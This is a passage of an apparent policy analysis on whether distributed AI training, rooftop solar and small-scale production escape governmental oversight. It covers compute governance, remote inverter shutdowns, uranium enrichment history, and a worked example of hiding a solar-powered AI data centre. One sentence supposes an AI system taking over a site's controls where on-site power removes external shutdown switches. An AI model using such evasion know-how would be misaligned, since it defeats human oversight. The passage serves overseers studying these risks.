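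Douillard and colleagues also removed the waiting. A small central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and sites that are slow or broken catch up later. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, the simulated system did 88 per cent of its possible useful work instead of 58 per cent. Companies with very large data centres therefore have a reason to adopt these methods even if they don't intend to scatter their chips.

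The main drawback of training on scattered computers is lower efficiency. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing the computing for a run by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one site for the same result, though this extrapolates a long way from small experiments. The loss at eight sites may already have shrunk, since Douillard and colleagues matched the test scores of ordinary training with eight groups, but they used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and frontier models are many times larger.

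### One company with many large sites

A rich company can avoid most of this trouble by paying for better cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a 10-gigawatt training run, which would use about as much power as all the Nvidia AI chips installed by the end of 2024. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Epoch AI calls this decentralized, although one company would run all the sites. In 100 days, the sites could together carry out 5 × 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

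The sites would train in the ordinary way, synchronising after every batch. Each batch would take nearly five seconds to process. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough fibre each synchronisation would take about 220 milliseconds, so the run would finish at most five days late. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings. The racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

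Companies have begun to spread AI training across multiple sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to train models on a network of large sites in different regions. Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide.

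Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Long links can fail, each region requires its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than a scattered network allows. Electricity is the main reason to spread out. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities worry about building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt.

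Europe has more to gain from distributed training. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that it would ease the continent's shortage of sites with enough power and the difficulty of agreeing which country should host a giant facility. It would not add any chips. The study puts Europe's working capacity at the start of 2026 at the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, against 1.4 million in the United States. Counting confirmed and likely projects, it projects 3.2 million for Europe and at least 19.4 million for the United States by 2030. The ratios are probably more reliable than the totals, because Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world around the start of 2026 was 15.7 million, far more than RAND's figures would suggest.

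Pooling could nevertheless let separate clusters train a frontier model together. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, 123,000 of them would carry out about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4 needed. The same chips could not train such a model in that time if they were divided among clusters that could not work together. Distributed training could therefore let more governments and companies train frontier models, which would make any agreement among them harder to reach.

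Linking large sites would mostly make it harder for overseers to count the computing power used to train one model. The sites themselves would be easy to find, since the smallest in Epoch AI's design would draw 300 megawatts. But an outsider looking at 23 such sites could not tell whether they were training one model or 23, so inspectors would have to add up all the capacity a company owns or rents. That seems manageable, because only about a dozen companies own enough capacity.

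Export controls on chips would work as before, but withholding electricity or land would be much less effective. A town, utility or US state that refused to host a giant data centre would once have held up the whole project, but now the company could leave out that site and use the other 22. Epoch AI concludes that the shortage of multi-gigawatt sites is unlikely to slow AI much.

A court could still stop the run with one order to the company. But if the company used something like Decoupled DiLoCo, an attack on a single site would do less damage than in lockstep training, where losing one site interrupts all the others. The other sites would carry on, and the run would lose only the missing site's share of the work. This weakens the kind of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because a saboteur would have to disable most of the sites, or the program that merges their updates,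 to stop the run.

### Many owners on the internet

Pooling hardware from many owners is much harder. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. The computing used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the 20-fold growth can continue.

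Covenant-72B, a 2026 run, trained a model with 72 billion parameters, and Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative run over the internet so far. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did, though at most 20 contributed at a time. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so roughly 160 chips were working at once. The network spent about 94.5 per cent of its time computing and the rest exchanging updates.

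The resulting model, Covenant-72B, was respectable but dated. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did a little worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem "a bit old fashioned" now.

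*Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Each machine held only one section of the model and passed its results to the next, so no participant ever had all the parameters. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a central cluster.

Central training has also become possible on a modest scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open project that uses donated computing and was due to finish the main stage of training on 1 December. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, or fragment of text. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the run occupies 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks for about three months. Those racks would draw a little over 2 megawatts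 at the power per rack that Epoch AI assumes for its 10-gigawatt design.

The sizes of these runs can be compared with a common rule of thumb, six operations for each active parameter and each token.

| Run | Hardware | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved participants, 112 chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
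| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines, mostly consumer, joining and leaving | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time, about 160 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Marin (2026) | 11 racks, 792 chips | 23 billion | 18.75 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Frontier data centre | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10^26 |

Covenant-72B was still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4, which was no longer the newest frontier model. Covenant-72B was about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which finished roughly 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing as fast as Epoch AI's longer trend implies.

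The harder limit is how many chips such networks can attract. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is twice the threshold for extra duties in the EU's AI Act but far below today's frontier. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt. Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that training runs on such networks could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, which it expects to sustain the current pace for three to six years. But at its own figure of 20-fold growth a year, 50-fold growth would take only about 1.3 years and 5,000-fold about 2.8.

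Networks of scattered computers would have to catch up with data centres that are still growing. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's comparison of December 2025 held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known one at 1.5 million. Frontier companies have little reason to join networks of strangers, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

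Jake Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is more optimistic about the networks and criticises the usual picture of a race between the United States and China for overlooking a third competitor. The growth since 2020 supports him better than the size of any finished run does. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains that after a 40-billion-parameter run, the company moved from proving that training over the internet works to training several useful models in parallel. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain company, reports plans to train a much larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B, but no result seems to have appeared.

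An inspector could hardly identify the participants in such a run by their buildings or electricity use, because one eight-chip server draws only about as much power as a dozen homes. But the organizers of a network open to strangers have to advertise it. Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard, and Lidin and colleagues counted their participants from a public blockchain. An official could watch the run online or join it. A private group would be harder to watch or join, but it would also have far fewer people to draw on.

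Withholding chips would affect Covenant-72B's participants, who needed expensive data-centre hardware, much more than Pluralis-8B's, who used consumer graphics cards. A government could not restrict consumer cards without interfering with millions of ordinary buyers. For now this gap in control is small, because Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth as much computing as Covenant-72B.

Neither network resembles the fully peer-to-peer system without an off-switch that worries Kryś and colleagues. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that scored each contribution and chose which to include, and participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, so either the run's operators or Cloudflare could have halted it. Pluralis-8B poses a different problem for inspectors, because seizing one participant's machine would give them only a fragment of the model.

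### Running a finished model

Running models is far easier to scatter than training them, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. A company could answer requests from a thousand places, provided each had enough closely linked chips to hold a copy of the model. This still limits where the largest models can run. At one byte per parameter, Marin's model would take up 535 gigabytes, over 20 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

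BigScience's *Petals* splits a model among volunteers' machines. It produces up to six tokens a second with a model of 70 billion parameters, which is fast enough for a conversation. At that speed, an AI agent would need almost two days to write a million tokens.

Most people will not need a network of scattered computers, because smaller models keep getting better. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general benchmarks. A model that runs on one card can run almost anywhere, with no large facility for an overseer to find.

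Falling prices point the same way. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that, in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

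Prices are an imperfect guide to the computing required. Companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, which would make prices fall faster than the computing required. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors also subsidise low prices by accepting losses. Another reader expects the cost of finished work to fall more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers, since somebody has to check the work and redo failed attempts.

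Even a much slower decline would undermine rules based on the size of a facility. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls only fivefold a year and demand stays the same. A service that fills a 100-megawatt data centre today would need 20 megawatts after one year and less than one megawatt after three. A 100-megawatt threshold set to catch that ability would miss it within a year, even if nobody had dispersed anything. The threshold would still catch the new systems that needed the most computing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that rules may not hold if they rely on training needing a large, detectable cluster. The analysis recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing.

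Total computing power still matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI systems working at once. A million copies need about a million times the computing power of one, wherever they run, so an overseer who tracks chips could limit how many copies an owner can run. The overseer would have to track chips outside the leading companies too, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If one copy could do serious harm, for example by helping somebody design a weapon, counting chips would offer little protection once the model could run on a single card.

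Reinforcement learning is making training more like running models, because chips can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the newest one is being sent. Prime Intellect, a start-up committed to decentralised training, used more than 800 machines for a reinforcement learning run called INTELLECT-2, with four times as much computing for generating attempts as for learning from them. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, which suggests that even Prime Intellect still found a central cluster more convenient.

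### What would settle the question

For a company with its own large sites, the engineering is mostly settled. The evidence still missing is a developer's announcement that it has trained a frontier model across distant regions, with figures for the time and computing lost.

A useful test for networks with many owners would be a training run with hundreds of participants and about 5 × 10^25 operations, a hundred times the size of Covenant-72B. It would show whether such a network can gather that much hardware. If the developers also trained a matching model on a central cluster with the same data, outsiders could measure the efficiency lost across that many sites instead of extrapolating from eight. At the 20-fold annual growth given by Epoch AI, such a run would come in late 2027. At the fivefold annual growth between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it would come around the start of 2029,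 when the frontier would again be far ahead.

Neither test would show how much computing a dangerous model needs. Researchers could measure that by repeating Epoch AI's comparison of consumer and frontier models using tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning how to make a pathogen. If models on a single graphics card matched frontier models on those tests within a year, control over large data centres would give governments about a year to prepare for each new danger. If the delay were five years or more, scattered computing would be a much smaller problem than its critics fear.

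## Does small-scale energy escape control?

Electricity generation has spread out much further than AI training has. The world installed nearly 700 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, up from 465 gigawatts in 2023, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* (2026). PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reports a forecast that homes, businesses and off-grid users will account for 42 per cent of the panels added up to 2030. Probably no other industry has moved so far from large plants to small units, so solar power is the best test of whether dispersal ends an overseer's leverage or passes it to the manufacturers.

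In a small solar system, panels turn sunlight into direct current, batteries store it, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that appliances and the grid use. Many inverters also connect to the internet so that owners can monitor the system's output and manufacturers can update the software.

### Pakistan's second power system

Pakistani households, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts of solar panels in the two years to June 2025, about the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants ever built in the country. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026), a study by the think tanks Ember and Renewables First, attributes this mainly to rising electricity prices, an unreliable grid and falling panel costs. About 7 million of Pakistan's 40 million households own panels, typically about five each. Small systems generated 28 per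 cent of the country's electricity in the year to June 2025, up from 10 per cent two years earlier. The gas plant at Nandipur, which has a fiftieth of the capacity that Pakistanis added in those two years, took eight years to go from government approval to operation.

Official statistics missed most of this growth. Owners can register their systems for net metering, which credits them for surplus power they feed into the grid. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* puts registered capacity at 5.3 gigawatts in April 2025, alongside an estimated 19 gigawatts that owners had not registered and 8.3 gigawatts with no grid connection. A regulator who relied on the register would have seen about a sixth of the total.

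Researchers therefore had to estimate the total in other ways. One group examined a sample of satellite images, scaled up the result to the whole country and got 27.5 gigawatts. Another interviewed 5,300 households and businesses and got 33. Chinese customs records showed 47 gigawatts of panels shipped to Pakistan by June 2025, which is an upper limit because some panels were still in storage or in transit. Renewables First combined these and other sources and settled on 38 gigawatts.

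The customs records are the simplest of these sources, because nearly all the panels came from one country and counting cargo is easier than counting rooftop installations. They also stay useful as the market changes. Nukta (2026), a Pakistani news outlet, puts imports at 54 gigawatts by March 2026, and Business Recorder's *Solar adoption* reports that monthly imports fell to $11.8 million in December 2025, the lowest in about four years. Officials who could not find individual systems could still follow the national total, but only because the panels were imported.

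Meanwhile, the grid was losing business. Large power stations generated 135 terawatt-hours in the year to June 2025, down from 154 three years earlier, according to pv magazine (2026). If the grid's running costs had stayed the same, each unit sold would have had to cover about 14 per cent more of them, and higher prices give more customers a reason to buy panels. A senior official predicted that rooftop output would exceed daytime demand in parts of the grid in 2026 (*Pak solar boom set to outstrip grid*, The Express Tribune, 2025).

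Pakistan's utilities have kept some control after dark. When fuel or capacity runs short, they cut off customers in turn, a practice known as load-shedding. During the fuel crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, solar largely met demand during the day, but the government brought back load-shedding in the evenings. A household with panels but no battery still needs the grid at night, so the utility can cut it off then.

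Batteries would remove that hold as well. Pakistan imported more than 4.5 gigawatts of storage in the first half of 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Battery storage imports cross 4.5GW in H1* (2026). The government may have encouraged this by reducing its payments for surplus power. *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW* (Bilal, 2026) reports that registered rooftop capacity had grown nearly 37-fold in six years before the change. Jones and colleagues expect owners to respond to the lower payments by buying batteries rather than going back to the grid. But a battery system that can supply power around the clock costs more than the panels, and many households could not afford one.

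### Data centres that generate their own power

A grid operator can normally meter a data centre's consumption, cut its supply or refuse to connect it at all. American companies may have to wait years for a large connection, so they have a strong reason to generate their own power, and they can afford the batteries. The operator then cannot measure their consumption or cut their supply. If a company keeps a grid connection as a backup, the operator can remove it but cannot stop the data centre from running.

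The fuel determines who gains the control that the operator loses. A gas plant that supplies 100 megawatts at 40 per cent efficiency burns roughly 600,000 cubic metres a day. That volume requires a pipeline, so the pipeline company can measure the supply and shut it off. Diesel generators of the same output would burn about 600,000 litres a day, enough to fill 20 large road tankers, which inspectors could count and police could turn back. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, so an overseer would have to act against the data centre itself.

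On-site power makes little difference to control over a law-abiding company, because a court can order it to shut down. It matters more if the people running the site ignore the order, or if an AI system has taken over the site's controls. A utility can cut the power with a switch outside the site, where neither can easily reach it, but with on-site power every switch is inside, and somebody may have to enter the building to use one.

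### Who makes the panels and batteries

Most of the equipment comes from China. *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives the shares of the largest companies and factories at each step of production in 2024. It also estimates how much of the demand outside China other countries could meet if Chinese supplies stopped. China's shares of solar production come from *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, by the American think tank CSIS, and its shares for batteries are IEA figures for manufacturing capacity.

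| Step | China's share | Largest company | Largest factory | Demand outside China that other countries could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon (purified silicon) | 93% | 27% | 6% | Less than half |
| Wafers (thin slices of silicon) | 97% | 17% | 9% | About a quarter |
| Solar cells | 92% | 12% | 3% | Just over half |
| Modules (finished panels) | 86% | 9% | 2% | Most |
| Battery cells | 85% | 19% | 4% | All |
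| Battery anode material | 97% | 8% | 5% | Little |

One wafer factory in Inner Mongolia can supply the combined solar demand of the European Union and India. The panels on millions of roofs therefore begin in some very large plants. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern for small products in general.

But company shares are much lower than country shares. No solar firm is as dominant as ASML or TSMC, and the largest panel maker has only 9 per cent of capacity. A foreign government that wanted to keep panels from a particular buyer would need the help of dozens of firms that badly want to sell. The seven largest Chinese panel makers lost close to $4 billion in 2024, and world wafer capacity is over one and a half times demand. Only the Chinese government has authority over most of these firms.

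Beijing could use that authority to slow other countries' growth more easily than to cut off their electricity. China has over 85 per cent of solar manufacturing capacity, while OPEC's members supply only about a third of the world's oil. But a country that loses its oil imports soon runs short of fuel, whereas the IEA points out that a shortage of new panels does not reduce the output of existing ones. The IEA estimates in *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* (2026) that a one-month halt in Chinese exports would cost solar factories elsewhere about $1 billion in output, and that a similar halt in battery supplies would cost foreign makers of electric cars about $17 billion.

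Buyers could also get around a ban on solar exports by paying more. Modules account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of a rooftop system in Europe and the United States, so if their price doubled, the system would cost 10 to 15 per cent more. American buyers already pay about 150 per cent more for modules than buyers in other major markets, partly because of tariffs. The IEA expects domestic factories to meet almost all American demand for finished panels by 2030, but those factories will still import polysilicon.

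The earlier steps are harder to replace. Chinese firms own about 85 per cent of the wafer capacity outside China, and most makers of the specialised machinery are also Chinese, because nearly all their customers are. The IEA expects no major change in the security of these supply chains before 2030.

### Mines and refineries

Geology determines where mines can be, but companies can ship ore anywhere for refining, so refining is often far more concentrated than mining. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the leading refining country's average share across energy minerals reached 70 per cent in 2025, up from 68 per cent in 2020. That country is usually China. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, gives China's shares for individual minerals.

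| Mineral | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2–8% | 47% |
| Cobalt | 2–8% | 76% |
| Nickel | 2–8% | 31% |
| Rare earths | 59% | 84% (magnet metals) |
| Graphite | 80% (natural) | 94% (battery grade) |

The first three rows share one range because BOFIT groups those metals together. One government can have power over a plant because of where it is, and another because of who owns it. Indonesia, for example, refines the most nickel, and its government can license or close the plants there, but Chinese firms control about 75 per cent of the country's nickel refining capacity.

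According to the IEA, new refineries outside the leading country cost from 20 to over 150 per cent more to build than those inside it, and about 50 per cent more to run. Some need equipment that only a few firms sell. Many minor metals are by-products of large copper, zinc and lead smelters, and the ore contains so little of them that a small workshop would have to process a great deal of copper or zinc to get a useful amount. Refining will therefore be hard to do on a small scale, even if robots make small mines cheap to run.

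Governments and companies are mostly adding rare earth mines, which does little to reduce the concentration of refining and magnet production. By 2035, countries other than the dominant supplier may be able to refine about two-thirds of the rare earths they mine and turn about one-third into magnets. An overseer who wanted to track materials for an automated economy should therefore give refineries priority over mines.

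It would be harder to restrict anyone through refineries. China has the strongest position, but it has its own aims and has already used rare earths in a trade dispute. Buyers can also reduce their exposure fairly cheaply. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. If rare earths tripled in price, a car would cost about 0.1 per cent more, so carmakers could afford expensive alternative sources, though these take years to develop. The leading country's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, and the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* projects 70 per cent for 2035 if companies complete their planned projects on time.

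### Switching off inverters from a distance

Export controls affect only new equipment, but the maker of an internet-connected inverter may have remote access to units it sold years ago. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. A message on their screens said that they could not be used in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom and told owners whom to contact.

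Accounts of what happened conflict. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It said that the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that a failed check had triggered the message automatically. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog Borncity, also includes reports of shutdowns in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. One owner in Costa Rica wrote that he had no electricity or water for 16 days, until Deye sent him a code.

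The cause seems to have been a commercial dispute. The American company Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye-made inverters in the United States, but other dealers were selling Deye's own brand there. Early reports suggested that Sol-Ark had disabled the devices, but it denied any control over Deye's actions, and its own inverters kept working. Owners' reports are anecdotal and do not show how many inverters stopped. But even by Deye's account, inverters in people's homes were checking whether Deye still allowed their use at that location. Deye had apparently installed this check to enforce a sales agreement, and engineers have proposed similar location checks for AI chips.

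In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The IEA's technology report confirms that American and European authorities looked into communication modules in imported inverters and batteries that year and warned of large-scale remote manipulation. An undocumented radio could let a manufacturer reach an inverter even if the owner had blocked its internet connection.

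A maker with this kind of access could disrupt a whole grid, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. If a lot of generation disappears at once, reserve plants must make up the difference, and if they can't, automatic systems disconnect customers. A study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, an industry association, found that an attacker who took over 3 gigawatts of generation could seriously affect Europe's grid. That is about the largest sudden loss that operators in continental Europe plan for, and it equals the capacity of 600,000 rooftop systems of 5 kilowatts each. Nobody could disable that many one by one, but a command from a central server could reach them all within minutes.

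According to Energy Global's *New report*, which summarises the study, more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts. The IEA counts about 200 gigawatts of solar panels in Europe that use Chinese-made inverters. The danger depends on how many of the devices are online and on the time of day, since switching off solar inverters at midnight would change very little.

Outsiders could also exploit the makers' access. Bitdefender, a security company, found weaknesses in the online platforms that Deye and another firm, Solarman, use to manage solar equipment. It says in *60 Hurts per Second* that the systems at risk produced 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar output.

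Governments have responded mainly by trying to keep this control within their own borders. Lithuania blocked Chinese suppliers' remote access to solar, wind and storage systems in 2024, and in 2025 India required rooftop inverters to send data only to servers in India. According to PV Tech, China does not allow remote control of devices in its own power grid, and Europe has no equivalent protection. A May 2025 written question in the European Parliament, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, asked why the European Commission treated Huawei as a risk in mobile networks but had taken no action on inverters. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* recommends allowing central control of small solar systems only from regions as secure as the European Union. This rule would keep central control but place it where European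 authorities could supervise it.

The United States restricted imports instead. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold, added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that threatens national security. According to the FCC (2026), security officials warned that foreign firms could turn the inverters off. The restriction applies only to new models, so shops can keep selling models the commission has already approved, and people can keep using the inverters they own.

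Makers can also keep updating the software of approved inverters until 1 January 2029, according to Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm. Banning updates would leave known security flaws in place, but updates also let a maker change what the device does. The rule therefore leaves foreign makers much of the access that worried the officials.

In the same decision, the commission restricted foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, because officials feared that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots". This part of the decision matters more for an economy of scattered automated workshops, because whoever can change the software of the robots that maintain them could stop or redirect production everywhere at once.

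### A data centre hidden among solar panels

A worked example shows how much of this would help an overseer find or stop a hidden AI project. Suppose somebody wants to run 100 megawatts of AI servers on solar power in Pakistan, either at one site or with one eight-chip server at each of many sites. Each server draws 10.2 kilowatts. Renewables First estimates that Pakistani panels produce on average 16.71 per cent of their maximum output, and a good system can reach 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that solar farms need 2 hectares per megawatt and that batteries must supply power for 16 hours a day. It leaves out cooling and battery losses, which would increase every figure except the number of sites.

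| | One site | One server per site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 1 | About 9,800 |
| Panels per site | 598 megawatts | 61 kilowatts |
| Land per site | 12 square kilometres | 1,220 square metres |
| Storage per site | 1,600 megawatt-hours | 163 kilowatt-hours |

If the panels average 20 per cent of their maximum output, the single site would need 500 megawatts of panels on 10 square kilometres, and each small site would need 51 kilowatts on about 1,000 square metres.

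Satellites would easily find an array 3.5 kilometres across, but each small site would need only about 127 panels, the combined total of 25 ordinary solar households, which might fit on the roof of a large barn. A satellite can see the panels but not what they power. Pakistan has roughly a million solar-powered irrigation wells, so an inspector would have to rule out a huge number of farms. A server on the grid would use over 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which would stand out on a rural household's bill, but a server running on its own panels would have no bill. The overseer would therefore largely lose the ability to see individual sites.

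Solar capacity can still be counted, but only for the country as a whole. All 9,800 sites together would need about 1.6 per cent of the solar capacity that Pakistan had in June 2025. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of that capacity was 33 times what the sites would need, so customs records would not reveal the project.

The power to withhold equipment passes mainly to the Chinese government, which could cut off supplies to a country but would struggle to block a single buyer. This is because anyone can buy 127 panels from a dealer, and dealers could resell panels imported for other customers.

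The ability to stop the equipment passes from the grid operator to the inverter makers. Remote shutdown works well on households that leave their inverters online, but somebody hiding a data centre would disconnect the inverters from the internet or choose older models that never had a connection. Remote shutdown is therefore much more dangerous to the public than to someone who expects it. A radio hidden from the owner could still allow shutdown, but an overseer would need the maker's help to use it.

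None of this would make the servers easier to obtain. The project would need about 78,000 AI chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of tracing than the panels that power them.

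## What happened when enrichment plants, drug laboratories and aircraft factories became small

Small solar systems have been spreading widely for only a few years, too short a time to show how long an overseer can rely on controlling their suppliers. Uranium enrichment, illegal drugs and wartime aircraft production give a longer record. Engineers found a way to enrich uranium in ordinary buildings, and governments responded by controlling the parts. Drug makers work in laboratories that police struggle to find, so governments restrict the chemicals they use. Germany split up its aircraft factories in 1944 because Allied bombers kept hitting them. Control lasted from a few months to about twenty years, depending mainly on how many suppliers the producers had and how easily they could replace what those suppliers sold.

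### Enrichment without the heat

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs need. Enrichment raises that share slightly for reactor fuel and much more for weapons. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes hundreds or thousands of large compressors. Operators later switched to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp estimated that a diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre and a typical centrifuge plant about 160, which is similar to a building where people prepare food.

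A centrifuge plant uses too little power for an infrared camera to pick it out, and from outside it can look like any other factory. It also leaks so little gas that instruments have to be within a few kilometres to detect it, so they help only if inspectors already know where to look. Iran worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before people outside any government exposed its plants in August 2002.

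Centrifuge plants that inspectors know about are also a problem. Inspectors are supposed to notice military use early enough for other governments to step in, but a plant's owner can switch from fuel to weapons material too quickly for that. A plant that supplies one commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of weapons a year.

Governments therefore relied more on controlling the designs, parts and materials needed to make centrifuges. These had already begun to spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied blueprints in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them to make material for its first bomb, and Khan later sold parts and designs to Iran and Libya. In response, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports and punish private dealers.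 Wood and colleagues thought the measure useful but hard to enforce, especially in poor countries. They also doubted that governments could agree on who may own centrifuges, because any country with reactors can say it needs a secure supply of fuel. Even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more.

### Do export controls still stop anyone?

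Export controls depend on states being unable to make the controlled parts themselves. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that this stopped being true of most states decades ago. He says nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold.

His main evidence is the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes and drew on conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Centrifuges had needed the best machine tools of the 1950s, but he found that this technical barrier wore away during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry caught up. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges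 with so few people and such modest technology that many or most developing countries could arguably do the same today. Kemp also cites American and British government studies, secret at the time, that support his view.

One reply is that export controls delay weapons programmes. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not test a complete set of 164 linked machines until April 2006. It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from export controls, because Iran also suspended some of the work for a while after 2003. Kemp accepts that a state has to be able to run a research programme, which Libya could not do and Iraq possibly could not either, and he thinks technical obstacles make such weaknesses worse. Export controls may therefore hold back badly organised governments long after they stop holding back competent ones.

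Controls also push buyers towards smugglers, who can leave a trail. After somebody exposed Iran's plants, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium that pointed to imported equipment, and investigators eventually identified Khan's network as the source. But they could not follow this trail until the plants were exposed, and a state that made every part itself would not leave one.

Another reply is that only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about twenty have worked on centrifuges. Kemp uses the same fact to support his own case. Most capable countries, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of a weapon, and he thinks they did so because they valued good relations with countries such as the United States more. He wants governments to concentrate on the fears and the desire for status that make a state want a bomb. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins praised the article,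 but he points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and that one article is unlikely to settle the question.

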